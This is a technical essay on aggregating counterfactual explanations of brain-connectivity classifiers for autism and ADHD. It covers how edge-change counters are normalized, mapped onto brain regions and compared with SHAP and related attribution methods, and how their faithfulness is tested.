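There is a structural reason to count both classes. Suppose an edge e favours class 1 everywhere, meaning that adding it never moves a graph from class 1 to class 0. If a counterfactual for a class-0 graph removed e, we could put e back and the label would stay at 1. The counterfactual would then be one edit closer to the original, so removing e was unnecessary. C₀⁻(e) must therefore be zero, and the same reasoning shows that C₁⁺(e) is zero. All changes to e are counted in C₀⁺ and C₁⁻.

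This argument holds as long as each edit in the counterfactual is necessary, even if the counterfactual isn't the nearest one. If Abrate and Bonchi's search finishes within its query budget, it ensures that each edit is necessary.

Abrate and Bonchi accordingly expect C₀⁺ and C₁⁻ to show the same pattern. If connecting two regions moves a control's graph towards the autism class, disconnecting them should move a patient's graph the other way. For an edge that favours class 0, the matching pair is C₀⁻ and C₁⁺. Counting over one class would give only half of each pair. The patients' graphs might show that the search often removes a certain edge, but not whether adding it to the controls' graphs would have the opposite effect.

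Sometimes all the counted changes to an edge are in the class that was left out. If we drop {AB, AC, BC} from the small example, the one remaining class-1 graph doesn't contain BC, so C₁⁻(BC) falls to zero. BC then looks irrelevant if we examine only class 1, even though C₀⁺(BC) is still 3. This is likely to happen in brain graphs, because about 90% of pairs of regions have no edge. An edge that occurs in 5% of the graphs in the autism class can be removed from at most that 5%, however strongly the classifier responds to it. There may be far more control graphs to which it can be added.

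For the same reason, the two counts should agree in direction but needn't be equal. When the classes differ in size, as they do in the ADHD data, it makes more sense to compare shares of graphs than totals.

Disagreement also arises when the effect of an edge depends on the rest of the graph. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if exactly one of AB and AC is present, and its inputs are the four graphs that have neither edge, only AB, only AC, and both. Adding AB flips the label of the graph with neither edge and the graph with only AC. Removing AB flips the label of the graph with only AB and the graph with both. Each of these pairs has one graph from each class, so all four counters for AB equal 1, as do all four for AC.

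If we had combined the counters into a single net score for class 1, C₀⁺ + C₁⁻ − C₀⁻ − C₁⁺, both edges would have scored zero, just like an edge that the classifier ignores. With the counters kept apart, an edge that scores in all four is a sign that its presence favours different classes in different graphs. (It could also mean that some searches ran out of queries before they had undone their unnecessary edits, so it is worth checking that first.)

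The group map that Qiao and Li produce for their autism classifier shows what goes missing without this separation. Their networks have weighted connections, so a counterfactual changes connection strengths by various amounts. They take the absolute size of each change, |ΔA_ij|, average it over all the test subjects at the New York University site, and give region i the score

s_i = Σ_j |ΔA_ij|.

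The highest scores are mainly in the insula, the supplementary motor area and the precentral gyrus. Qiao and Li point out that earlier studies of autism also report these regions. But the map doesn't show whether connections there are stronger or weaker in the autism class. Suppose one connection gets stronger by 0.3 in every counterfactual from control to autism and weaker by 0.3 in every one from autism to control, which is the symmetry one would hope to see. Suppose another connection moves up or down by 0.3 at random in both classes. The average absolute change is 0.3 for both connections, but keeping the sign and the starting class would distinguish them.

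Qiao and Li also lose the direction at an earlier stage, because they define the strength of a connection as the absolute value of the correlation. Two regions whose activity rises and falls together can therefore have the same connection strength as two whose activity moves in opposite directions.

### From one person to a map of the brain

The counters can summarise a single graph as well as a dataset. Abrate and Bonchi's search is random, so repeating it on one person's graph gives different counterfactuals. They generate about 1,000 for one person and show the changes in a bar chart, which is still a local explanation but a more stable one than any single counterfactual. If an edge has a 10% chance of appearing in each counterfactual and the runs are independent, 1,000 runs will estimate that chance to within about two percentage points. More runs would reduce the error due to the random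 search, but they wouldn't show whether the same edge matters for anyone else.

To explain the classifier globally, one adds up the edge changes over everyone in the dataset. The counts for individual edges can be very low. With Autoencoders, the median counterfactual in the autism data is 3.8 edits away from the original graph, so one counterfactual for each of the 101 children gives a few hundred changes among 6,670 possible edges. Most edges will have a count of zero, and many of the rest will have a count of 1.

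Grouping is one way around this. Abrate and Bonchi assign the regions to the lobes of the brain and other large divisions, and draw a heatmap in which each cell stands for a pair of divisions. The simplest version of such a map takes one of the four counters, C, and gives the cell for divisions L and M the total

H(L, M) = Σ C(uv),

where the sum runs over every possible edge uv with u in L and v in M. The cells on the diagonal hold the edges within one division. A reader can take in such a map at a glance, which is hardly true of a list of several thousand edges, and neuroscientists are used to thinking in these divisions.

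The divisions vary a lot in size, which is a problem. The Automated Anatomical Labeling atlas, which supplies the 116 regions in the autism data, has 78 regions in the cortex, 26 in the cerebellum and 12 in subcortical structures, according to *Multivariate Classification of Major Depressive Disorder*. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of regions.

| Location of edge | Possible edges | Share of total |
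|---|---|---|
| Within the cortex | 3,003 | 45.0% |
| Cortex to cerebellum | 2,028 | 30.4% |
| Cortex to subcortical | 936 | 14.0% |
| Within the cerebellum | 325 | 4.9% |
| Cerebellum to subcortical | 312 | 4.7% |
| Within subcortical structures | 66 | 1.0% |

If a search changed pairs of regions at random, the total within the cortex would be about 45 times the total within the subcortical structures. A heatmap of totals would then show a striking pattern that did not come from the classifier.

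*Modeling differences in neurodevelopmental maturity of the reading network* shows how the comparison with group size can reverse a conclusion. Its whole-brain model used 79,800 connections, of which 4,000 met the criterion for significance. About 66% of those 4,000 linked regions in different functional networks, and 34% linked regions in the same one. Connections between networks made up an even larger share of all 79,800. Relative to what was available, the model therefore favoured connections within networks, rather than relying mostly on communication between networks, as one might conclude from the 66% alone.

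The obvious remedy is to divide each total by the number of possible edges, as Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) do in *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers* when they map which connections their models use. But a small group's cell can then stand out on the map because of one edge. Thirty changes to a single edge within the subcortical structures would give that cell an average of 0.45 changes per possible edge, whereas the same thirty changes within the cortex would give 0.01. Smaller groups make this more likely. *A Study of Brain Networks Associated with Swallowing Using Graph-Theoretical Approaches* counts 8 of the 26 cerebellar regions as belonging to the vermis, the strip between the two hemispheres of the cerebellum. A map that gave the vermis its own row would have a cell with just 28 possible edges.

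Neither version shows how the changes are spread within a cell. The earlier rule about two edges out of three gives AB, AC and BC the same role, but if A and B are in one lobe and C and D in another, both versions wrongly make one cell look more important. In the class-1 removals, the first lobe has a total of 3, from AB, and the second has 0. The cell between the lobes has 5, from AC and BC, so by total the links between the lobes seem to matter most. Averaged over possible edges, the first lobe seems to matter most, with 3 against 1.25 for the links between the lobes, because that cell includes the irrelevant AD and BD.

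Abrate and Bonchi also produce scores for single regions. The most direct score for a region is the sum of a counter over all the edges that touch it. In the example, the C₁⁻ counts give 6 for A, 5 each for B and C, and 0 for D, which correctly marks D as irrelevant. Region scores work well for finding a hub. If a classifier relies on the edges from one region to twenty others, that region's score will be many times higher than any of theirs. But every edge contributes equally to the regions at both its ends. When a single edge is responsible, both regions get the same score, and the scores don't show that the link between them mattered.

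Sums over regions can hide differences completely if increases and decreases cancel. Lanciano and colleagues found this in the autism data. For each of the 116 regions, they added up the fractions of children who had each of its edges, once for autistic children and once for controls. The two sets of totals were almost identical, and no region stood out. Most differences for individual edges were also close to zero, but sets of only six or seven regions contained enough small differences in the same direction to separate many of the children by group. A net score for each region that subtracts removals from additions could hide differences in the same way.

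### Three classifiers and three heatmaps

Abrate and Bonchi drew heatmaps for three classifiers trained on the same autism data. The regions that stood out for the autism class were deep grey matter (clusters of neurons well below the cortex, including the striatum) with Contrast Subgraphs, the frontal lobe with Autoencoders, and the cerebellum with Graph2Vec.

The first result is the easiest to understand, because Contrast Subgraphs uses only the edges within its two sets of regions. In one solution that Lanciano and colleagues describe, the sets have seven and six regions, so at most 36 of the 6,670 pairs can affect the classifier. A finished search would keep only changes to those pairs, and the heatmap would show where in the brain the two sets lie. The set that is denser in autistic children fits the reports of strong connections to the striatum, so a concentration in deep grey matter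 is about what one would expect. The size of the deep grey matter division could not explain a high total, because it contains so few of the possible edges.

The frontal lobe, by contrast, is a large part of the cortex, so it would collect many changes even from a random search. How the classifier represents a graph may also affect which edges are changed. In all their own experiments, Gutiérrez Gómez and Delvenne fed their autoencoder the third power of the adjacency matrix, whose entry for regions i and j is the number of three-step walks between them. Removing the edge between u and v destroys, among others, every walk that goes from a neighbour of u through u and v to a neighbour of v. In a graph with 667 edges, a region has 11.5 neighbours on average, so an edge between two average regions is part of about 130 such walks. An edge between two regions with 30 neighbours each is part of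 about 900. A search for the smallest set of edits would therefore tend to find edges between well-connected regions, because changing one alters more of the classifier's input. A bright area on the heatmap might then partly reflect where the well-connected regions are.

Graph2Vec needs the most caution, because Narayanan and colleagues build its "words" from neighbour counts, not region names. If we swapped the names of cerebellar and frontal regions throughout the dataset, the classifier would assign the same labels, but the bright area would move to the frontal lobe. The heatmap shows that edits in the cerebellum effectively flipped this classifier's output, probably because the cerebellar regions have a distinctive pattern of connections in these graphs.

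Even the pattern may not be exactly where the edits are. Changing one edge alters the number of neighbours of the regions at its two ends, which changes the words centred on those regions and on all their neighbours, even when each word extends only one step from its centre. For two average regions in a graph of 667 edges, one edit can change up to 25 of the 116 one-step words. An edit in the cerebellum could therefore flip the label by changing a word centred somewhere else.

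These details explain some of the differences between the heatmaps, but classifiers can also reach similar accuracy using different connections. Experiments by Adkinson and colleagues show how easily this happens with brain data. They used four datasets with over 12,000 participants in total to predict 13 outcomes, including age, sex, cognitive abilities and psychiatric measures. For each outcome, they ranked all the connections by how strongly they correlated with it in the training data, divided the ranking into ten equal parts, and trained a separate model on each part, so that no two of these models shared a connection.

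Many of the models built from lower-ranked connections did almost as well as the model built from the top tenth, the connections that a researcher would normally keep. In a sample of 1,291 young people from Philadelphia, the correlations between predicted and actual executive function scores were modest: 0.33 for the top tenth, 0.32 for the second and 0.31 for the sixth. When Adkinson and colleagues tested the Philadelphia models on a different dataset, the correlations were 0.14 for the top tenth and 0.13 for the ninth.

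Adkinson and colleagues then grouped the connections by functional network, much like grouping edges by lobe. Connections between the visual association and frontoparietal networks were prominent in the model of executive function that used the top tenth of connections, and less prominent in the models that used the next four tenths. Across all the comparisons, one model's network map explained 13% of the variance in another's on average. For executive function in the Philadelphia sample, the maps for the first and third tenths shared only 0.5% of their variance. Some of this divergence comes from the design, which prevented the models from using the same connections. The models could still have used different connections between the same networks, but they mostly didn't.

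According to Adkinson and colleagues, this is likely because activity in different parts of the brain is highly correlated, so information about the outcome is spread over many connections and a model can pick it up in many places. This does not settle whether we can learn anything about autism from any of the three autism heatmaps. Retraining each type of classifier on separate groups of children would also show how much of the disagreement comes from the type itself. If two versions of Autoencoders differed as much as Autoencoders and Graph2Vec do, we could learn little about either method from the contrast between the frontal lobe and the cerebellum.

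## Whether frequently changed edges are important edges

Using the edge counters as an explanation assumes that edges that change often matter a lot to the classifier. This assumption is also common outside work on graphs. *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) defines a feature's importance as how often it changes across counterfactuals. For graphs, Abrate and Bonchi say in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* that an edge's frequency can be read directly as its importance.

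The number of times an edge is changed is a partial guide to its importance. If a search finishes, every edit it keeps was necessary in that counterfactual, so any edge that is counted affected the classifier's output at least once. But the size of the count also depends on the graphs in the dataset and on how the search picks its edits.

### Opportunities to change

A search can remove an edge only from graphs that have it and add it only to graphs that lack it. A graph in the autism data has roughly 667 edges and lacks the other 6,003, and the oblivious search, because of its fair coin, splits its edits equally between the two groups. Each edit therefore has a 1 in 1,334 chance of removing a given present edge and a 1 in 12,006 chance of adding a given absent one, so a present edge is changed nine times as often.

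Suppose an edge occurs in a share p of the graphs. The average chance that a random edit changes it is

p/1,334 + (1 − p)/12,006 = (1 + 8p)/12,006.

An edge that occurs in 90% of the graphs receives 4.6 times as many random edits as one that occurs in 10%, regardless of the classifier.

The second phase of the search undoes edits that made no difference, so this bias doesn't produce counts for edges that the classifier ignores, but it does distort comparisons among the edges that the classifier uses. If the first phase needs 300 edits to flip the label, it removes about 22% of the edges that were present and adds about 2.5% of those that were absent, and the second phase can only choose among those edits. When removing one edge and adding another would have the same effect, the removal is about nine times as likely to be counted.

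Dividing by the number of opportunities deals with part of this. For additions to class-0 graphs, the corrected rate is

R₀⁺(e) = C₀⁺(e) / (number of class-0 pairs in which e was absent from the original graph).

For removals from class-1 graphs, C₁⁻(e) is divided by the number of class-1 pairs in which e was present. The other two counters are normalized the same way.

The classifier in the earlier example, which requires at least two of the edges AB, AC and BC, treats the three edges identically, but their removal counts C₁⁻ were 3, 3 and 2. AB and AC were present in all five class-1 pairs and BC in only three. Dividing by these numbers gives corrected rates of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.67. For additions, the raw counts of 2, 3 and 3 become 0.67, 0.60 and 0.60. The small remaining differences are due to how many edits each graph needed.

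The correction is unreliable for rare edges. If an edge is present in three class-1 graphs and the search removes it from one of them, its rate is 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. A ranking by corrected rate will tend to put such edges at the top unless it excludes edges that had few opportunities to be changed.

The rate also leaves the nine-to-one bias in place, because it doesn't take account of how often the search proposed each edit. A baseline of random edits does. For each counterfactual, keep the number of additions a and removals b, but imagine that they fell at random on the edges available. With M possible edges, the expected counts are

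expected C₀⁺(e) = Σ a/(M − |E|), over class-0 pairs in which e was absent,

expected C₁⁻(e) = Σ b/|E|, over class-1 pairs in which e was present.

Suppose there are 50 class-1 graphs with 667 edges each, each counterfactual removes five edges, and edge e is present in 40 of the graphs. Random removals would give e an expected count of 40 × 5/667 = 0.3, so an actual count of 6 is 20 times the baseline. A count of 1 means very little, because 250 random removals would include more than 200 different edges.

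The same baseline helps in reading the heatmaps. Abrate and Bonchi expected additions in one class to mirror removals in the other, and they found a high level of this symmetry in all six of their heatmaps. But random edits would also produce a fairly symmetrical heatmap, because the coin flip leads to equal numbers of proposed additions and removals, and large divisions of the brain receive more of both. Symmetry would be better evidence if it held for the ratio of actual to expected counts.

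### Graphs that need many edits

A graph that needs 20 edits adds ten times as much to the counters as one that needs 2. To give every graph the same influence, one can weight each change by the inverse of the edit distance:

W₁⁻(e) = Σ 1/d(G, G′), over class-1 pairs in which the search removed e.

Each pair now contributes a total of 1 across all the edges, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose one edge is changed in 10 counterfactuals that each make two edits, and another is changed in 15 counterfactuals that each make twenty. The raw counts are 10 and 15, but the weighted counts are 5 and 0.75.

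Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, apply this weighting to tabular data. On three credit and income datasets, the weighting barely changed the feature rankings. The rank correlation between the weighted and unweighted versions ranged from 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings.

That result probably doesn't hold for brain graphs. Albini and colleagues ranked the features for one input at a time, using the 100 nearest data points of the other class as its counterfactuals. Real data points tend to differ in many features, so the number of changes, and therefore the weight, would not vary much. But with Sub2Vec, the number of edits varies more than a hundredfold between graphs.

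Neither raw nor weighted counts are entirely correct, because graphs far from the boundary dominate the raw counts, while weighted counts give a single edit to a graph right beside the boundary as much weight as twenty edits elsewhere. Reporting both takes no extra work, and an edge that ranks highly on only one of them should be examined more closely.

Unequal class sizes have a similar effect when counters are added across classes. Suppose that a classifier of the ADHD data puts 330 people in class 0 and 190 in class 1, matching the diagnoses. If the search adds an edge to 10% of the class-0 graphs and removes it from 10% of the class-1 graphs, the sum C₀⁺ + C₁⁻ is 33 + 19 = 52, and 63% of it comes from the controls (class 0). Averaging the two corrected rates instead gives the classes equal weight.

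The predicted classes could be far more imbalanced than the diagnoses. Three of the four classifiers that Abrate and Bonchi trained on the ADHD data had accuracies between 62% and 64%, and labelling everybody a control would have achieved 63.5%. A classifier that labelled nearly everybody a control would put very few graphs in class 1, making its class-1 counters almost useless. The published heatmaps cover only the autism data, where the two diagnostic groups are almost the same size.

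### When the search has already seen the labels

The data-driven search picks edges according to how much more often they occur in one diagnostic group than in the other, so its counts partly describe the labelled data. If two edges have the same effect on the classifier but weights of 18 and 2, the first phase proposes the edge with the higher weight nine times as often. Calculating these weights doesn't require querying the classifier, so a final ranking that resembles them is poor evidence that the classifier has learned the difference between the groups.

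Edges with a weight of zero or less rarely appear in the data-driven counts. The counts will therefore probably miss an edge that the classifier relies on if it is equally common in both groups, or if the classifier associates it with the wrong group. Finding such edges is especially important in an audit.

The second phase counteracts this bias because it attempts to undo the most typical edits first, while the graph is still far from the boundary and most attempts succeed. It is hard to predict which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between classifiers.

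Abrate and Bonchi used the oblivious search for their published heatmaps and region scores, so this circularity doesn't affect those results. The oblivious search needs more queries, but that seems acceptable when the aim is to count edges. The data-driven version is better suited to finding a counterfactual for one person quickly.

### Interchangeable edges

A graph usually has many counterfactuals, and a count depends on which of them the search returns. An example adapted from Albini and colleagues makes this concrete. A classifier returns 1 if a graph has edge e₁ together with either e₂ or both e₃ and e₄. A fifth edge, e₅, has no effect. The original graph has none of the five, and a counterfactual adds them all. (Albini and colleagues print the example with the changes in the opposite direction, where e₁ would not be necessary by their own definition.)

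Counting changes in this counterfactual gives all five edges the same importance, including e₅, which the classifier ignores. If the search then tries undoing the edits one at a time in random order, keeping each reversal that leaves the label flipped, it always retains the change to e₁ and undoes the change to e₅. A third of the time, it tries e₂ before e₃ and e₄ and ends with changes to e₁, e₃ and e₄. Otherwise it ends with changes to e₁ and e₂.

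| Edge | Weighted count, all five edits | Share of counterfactuals after undoing | Weighted count after undoing | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| e₂ | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| e₃ | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| e₄ | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| e₅ | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the Shapley values, a standard way of sharing credit, explained below. Once the search has undone the unnecessary edits and we average over many runs, the counts rank the edges in the same order as the Shapley values. A single run would miss either e₂ or both e₃ and e₄.

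Experiments by Albini and colleagues also suggest that undoing unnecessary changes matters much more than weighting. When they reduced each counterfactual to changes that were all necessary, the rank correlation between the old and new frequency rankings ranged from 0.03, or almost no relation, to 0.77, depending on the dataset. In the autism data, the great majority of Abrate and Bonchi's searches should have finished undoing their unnecessary edits, because the 90th percentile of queries was between 275 and 618 for the four classifiers, far below the cap.

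Even when every search finishes, removals are split among interchangeable edges, so each edge's count can be low. Under the earlier rule, a child with more than 62 edges among a particular 15 regions probably belongs to the autism group. A graph with 67 such edges needs to lose five, and any five will do. Fifty of these graphs would produce 250 removals spread over 105 possible edges, or about 2.4 each. None of these edges would stand out, although the rule depends only on them. Adding up the counts within a suitable group of regions would reveal the pattern, but only if someone had thought to choose that group.

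How two edges share a count depends on whether the search adds or removes them. If a classifier returns 1 when either edge is present, a search starting from a graph with neither will add only one, so the additions are split between them. A search starting from a graph with both must remove both, so each gets the full count of removals. If the classifier instead requires both edges, each gets the full count of additions and the removals are split. Comparing C₀⁺ with C₁⁻ for a suspicious pair can therefore show whether the edges are substitutes or are both required.

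Counting pairs of edges that change together would be even more informative. In the earlier example, two classifiers that combine the edges p, q, r and s differently had identical single-edge counts. Pair counts would distinguish them, because for a graph with none of the four edges, one classifier's nearest counterfactuals add p with q or r with s, while the other's add p with r or q with s. Brain graphs have about 22 million possible pairs of edges, so counting pairs is only practical for edges that already have high counts.

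### Decisive edges with low counts

An edge can also score low because the search seldom tries it. For example, a classifier might return 1 for any graph with edge e, and otherwise follow a complicated rule for which the first phase typically needs 300 random edits. If none of the 52 controls has e and the classifier puts them all in class 0, the nearest counterfactual for each control adds only e, so an exact search would give e a count of 52. The oblivious search proposes e in only about 2.5% of its runs, so with one run per graph the expected count is about 1.

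Weighting by inverse distance helps a little, because a counterfactual with one edit gives that edge the full weight of 1. Repeating the search and keeping only the closest counterfactual helps more, but 100 runs would still miss e about 8% of the time. For a classifier like this, trying every possible single edit takes fewer queries than 100 runs. It needs 6,670 per graph, about as many as 42 typical searches with Contrast Subgraphs. One could do this for a sample of graphs to check the counts, although it would not find a decisive pair of edges.

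### Change frequency and SHAP

Most studies that use change frequency compare it with SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among the features of an input. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which shares out a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the payoff when only the players in the set S take part. With m players, the Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|!·(m − |S| − 1)!/m!]·(v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

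where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i. This is the average difference that i makes on joining, taken over all the orders in which the players could join.

In SHAP, the players are features and the payoff is the classifier's score, such as a predicted probability. To calculate v(S), SHAP keeps the input's own values for the features in S, fills in the rest from other data points, and averages the resulting scores. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the input's score and the average score. For a brain graph with 6,670 possible edges, an exact calculation would involve 2^6,670 sets, so in practice researchers have to approximate the values. SHAP also creates graphs that take some of their edges from one person and the rest from another, and these can be unrealistic too.

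SHAP and change frequency measure different things. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Kommiya Mothilal and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a model that returns 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. For an input with both features equal to 1, SHAP gives x₁ much more credit because its coefficient is larger. But lowering x₁ alone to 0.88 or x₂ alone to 0.49 flips the output, so a set of counterfactuals may change either feature.

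Kommiya Mothilal and Tan take their importance score from DiCE, a program that generates several counterfactuals for an input and favors ones that differ from each other. A feature's score is the share of these counterfactuals that change it, and averaging over many inputs gives a global score. They compared this score with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's output near one input. On German-Credit, a dataset with 20 features, the correlation with either method was below 0.25, and it could become negative as they generated more counterfactuals. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th had the highest DiCE scores for 98% of the inputs.

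The reward for diversity causes part of this disagreement. Once a set contains a counterfactual that changes the obvious feature, DiCE can increase diversity by changing other features, so the frequencies even out. Without the diversity reward, the agreement with LIME and SHAP on German-Credit was moderate. Random searches from the same brain graph will also produce varied counterfactuals, though they don't reward diversity.

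Kommiya Mothilal and Tan also tested features directly. To measure necessity, they allowed only one feature to change and recorded how often a counterfactual existed. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let everything else change, and recorded how far the success rate fell. On German-Credit, changing only one of LIME's or SHAP's top three features produced a counterfactual less than half the time, while changing the remaining features almost always did. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it compares changing one feature with changing seventeen. Holding a top feature fixed made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in data for assessing drilling prospects, where LIME and SHAP rankings sometimes differed from rankings by necessity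 or sufficiency.

For brain graphs, holding one edge fixed would almost never prevent a counterfactual, because thousands of other edges can still be changed. A more sensitive test would measure how many extra edits the search needs when the edge is fixed. If fixing a frequently changed edge requires no extra edits, other edges can easily substitute for it in changing the classifier's prediction.

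### Frequencies with a spread

For each case, *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) calculates the share of counterfactuals that change a feature, then reports the mean and standard deviation across cases. It uses 200 cases with 10 counterfactuals each, on a dataset about traffic accident severity in Addis Ababa and another about loan applications.

In the accident data, driving experience had the highest FLEX score, 0.34 ± 0.24, followed by the cause of the accident at 0.33 ± 0.23 and the type of junction at 0.29 ± 0.24. SHAP ranked the same three features highest, but in a different order. For loans, both methods ranked credit score first, with a FLEX score of 0.76 ± 0.24. Across all the features, the rank correlation between the two methods is about 0.77 for accidents and 0.75 for loans.

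SHAP and FLEX agree less closely on how much the features differ in importance. Credit score is about 29 times as important as loan amount according to SHAP, but less than 5 times as important according to FLEX. A frequency records only whether a feature changed, so a feature that decides a few borderline cases can get a fairly high score.

The standard deviation mainly shows how much cases differ from each other, although Keshtmand and colleagues present it as a measure of uncertainty. The standard error of a mean over 200 cases would be about 0.24/√200 = 0.017, which is small enough to separate most of the features, though not driving experience from the cause of the accident. The large spread also means that a global score of 0.34 describes few individual cases well. Keshtmand and colleagues also calculated scores for small groups of similar accidents. In the two groups they compared with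 the global scores, the correlations were only 0.35 and 0.50. Each group had five cases, so chance may explain much of the difference.

The edge counters could easily add a spread of this kind by running the search several times for each graph. The spread would distinguish an edge that changes in a tenth of the runs for everyone from one that changes in every run for a tenth of the people, even though their raw totals are the same. FLEX, however, starts only from undesirable outcomes (severe accidents and rejected loans), so it lacks the check that counting over both classes provides.

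FLEX also sets a minimum size for a change to count. With a higher minimum, credit score lost much of its lead because many of its changes were small. An edge is either present or absent, but the correlation thresholded to produce it is continuous. One could check how far each changed edge's correlation was from the threshold, and report separately the edges that a slight change in the scan would have added or removed.

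*Explainable Counterfactual Reasoning in Depression Medication Selection at Multi-Levels (Personalized and Population)* (2025) aggregates 10 counterfactuals per patient and finds that depressed mood and loss of sexual interest strongly influence a model's choice of medication, while weight loss hardly matters. These findings fit clinical understanding, which is reassuring about the model but doesn't validate the scores, because accurate scores for a bad model would not fit it. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) compares each feature's distribution in a positive and a negative set of counterfactuals and ranks features by how much the two distributions differ. This uses more information than a count when features are continuous. For an edge, each distribution reduces to the share of graphs that contain it, so the method would add little.

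### Shapley values for the changes alone

*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) applies Shapley values to a single counterfactual. In its method, CounterShapley, the players are the features that changed, and the payoff for a set of players is the score after making only those changes. In one example, a credit card application has a score of 0.2, and raising the applicant's salary and age takes it to 0.95. CounterShapley attributes 53.3% of the increase to salary and 46.7% to age.

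With K changes, the calculation requires scoring 2^K versions of the input. That is four versions for the autism patient whose label flips after two edits, 512 for a counterfactual with nine edits and about a million for one with twenty. For 134 edits, the median for Sub2Vec, the calculation is infeasible without sampling.

CounterShapley also needs a score, which Abrate and Bonchi's black box doesn't return. With only labels, it would often give the same weights as the inverse-distance correction. Albini and colleagues prove that if restoring any of the changes, alone or together, brings back the original label, every change has the same Shapley value. Each of d changes then gets 1/d, as it does under the correction.

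A finished search guarantees only that restoring any single edit returns the graph to its original class. If each edge favours the same class in every graph, restoring several edits also does so, because it moves the graph at least as far back towards that class as restoring one of them. This holds for the linear classifier built on Contrast Subgraphs, so its weighted edge counts are exact sums of Shapley values. Restoring several edits may not return the graph to its original class if the presence of one edge reverses the effect of another.

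These Shapley values describe only the counterfactuals that the search returned. They divide credit fairly within each one but can't correct for edges that the search rarely proposed.

### Counting only changes that matter on their own

*From local counterfactuals to global feature importance* (Alfeo, Zippo and colleagues, 2023) introduces BoCSoR (Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio), a measure of feature importance for brain connectivity data. It uses only people whose data lie close to someone in the other class. For each person, the method finds the nearest neighbours in the other class, tries evenly spaced points towards each one, and keeps the closest point with a different label. It then restores one feature at a time to its original value. A feature's importance is the number of people for whom restoring that feature alone reverts the label.

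The restoring step is necessary because a point partway between the original person and another differs from the original in practically every feature, so counting how often each feature changes would give every feature the same score.

Alfeo and colleagues tested BoCSoR on artificial data with known informative features and increasingly noisy copies of them. Its results broadly agreed with SHAP's and differed most on features that were strongly correlated with others. In a second test, where some features were exact duplicates, BoCSoR gave the duplicated informative features more importance than SHAP did for all three types of classifier. Alfeo and colleagues take this as evidence that BoCSoR handles correlated features better than SHAP.

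How duplicate edges should be scored depends on what the scores are for. SHAP tends to divide credit between duplicates, which is sensible if someone wants to add the scores. A neuroscientist looking for every connection worth studying would rather both duplicates scored highly. The artificial data can't show which method is right, because they provide only an expected order of importance and no correct values.

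The brain data came from the Human Connectome Project and covered more than a thousand people, with 30,135 connections among 246 brain regions. One task was to tell whether a person was looking at fearful faces or simple shapes. On the same near-boundary cases, BoCSoR took 185.1 seconds and SHAP took 2,604.2 seconds. On a second task, about social interactions, the times were 169.6 and 2,618.3 seconds. The two methods' rankings partly agreed. On the faces task, their disagreements were again concentrated among highly correlated connections, but this pattern was unclear on the social task.

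BoCSoR's results depend on how finely it divides the path between two people. In the faces task, it found a counterfactual for 53% of the near-boundary cases with two steps and 88% with ten. Larger steps also tend to leave the counterfactual further past the boundary, where restoring one of its 30,135 connections is less likely to bring back the original label.

The method would need changes to handle graphs with unweighted edges, because such an edge is either present or absent, with no halfway point. It could also miss edges that substitute for each other. If a classifier needs only one of two edges and the counterfactual has added both, removing one leaves the label flipped, so neither edge counts as relevant. Abrate and Bonchi's search would undo one of the two additions and keep the other. Once their search has finished, BoCSoR's test would rule out none of the remaining edits, because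 they all already pass it.

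## Testing the aggregate on classifiers whose rule is known

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the classifier arrives at its labels. An edge aggregate is faithful to the extent that the classifier responds to the edges with high counts, in the direction the counts show. It can be faithful even if those edges have nothing to do with autism. For example, if a classifier had learned to detect head movement in the scanner, a faithful aggregate would pick out the connections that head movement distorts.

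Checking an aggregate against domain knowledge is probably a weaker test than checking it against a known rule. *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* cites earlier research linking autism to both deep grey matter and the cerebellum, the areas that stood out in the heatmaps for Contrast Subgraphs and Graph2Vec. The two heatmaps differ, but both have support in the literature. Researchers have reported differences in so many parts of the brain that an inaccurate heatmap could probably match published findings too.

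*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can do well on one direct measure of faithfulness and badly on another. The clearest check is a white-box test, which applies the method to a classifier with a known rule to see whether the explanation recovers that rule.

### The two region sets

Abrate and Bonchi's white-box test uses the Contrast Subgraphs classifier for the autism data. This classifier separates the children with a linear boundary on two edge counts, x and y. x is the number of edges inside the set of regions that is denser in controls, and y is the number inside the set that is denser in autistic children. An edge can affect the label only if both its ends are in the same set.

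Abrate and Bonchi drew the scores of the 116 regions as a heatmap with one row for each of the four counters. They then marked the members of the control-dense set on two rows and the members of the autism-dense set on the other two. They report that the marks "fall exactly on the darker cells" and conclude that the aggregate captures the classifier's logic exactly.

The search almost guarantees this match, so the match is not very impressive. A finished search keeps only edits that affect x or y. Nearly all the searches must have finished, so regions outside the sets had almost no chance of scoring above zero.

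The direction of the changes is also mostly determined in advance. If the boundary slopes upward, an edge that lies only in the autism-dense set always favours the autism class, so changes to it in finished searches can be counted only in C₀⁺ and C₁⁻.

The search doesn't guarantee that every member of a set scores highly, and Abrate and Bonchi don't report how much the sets overlap with the highest-scoring regions. One could measure this for a set of 15 regions by counting how many of the 15 highest-scoring regions it contains. It would contain about two of 15 regions picked at random.

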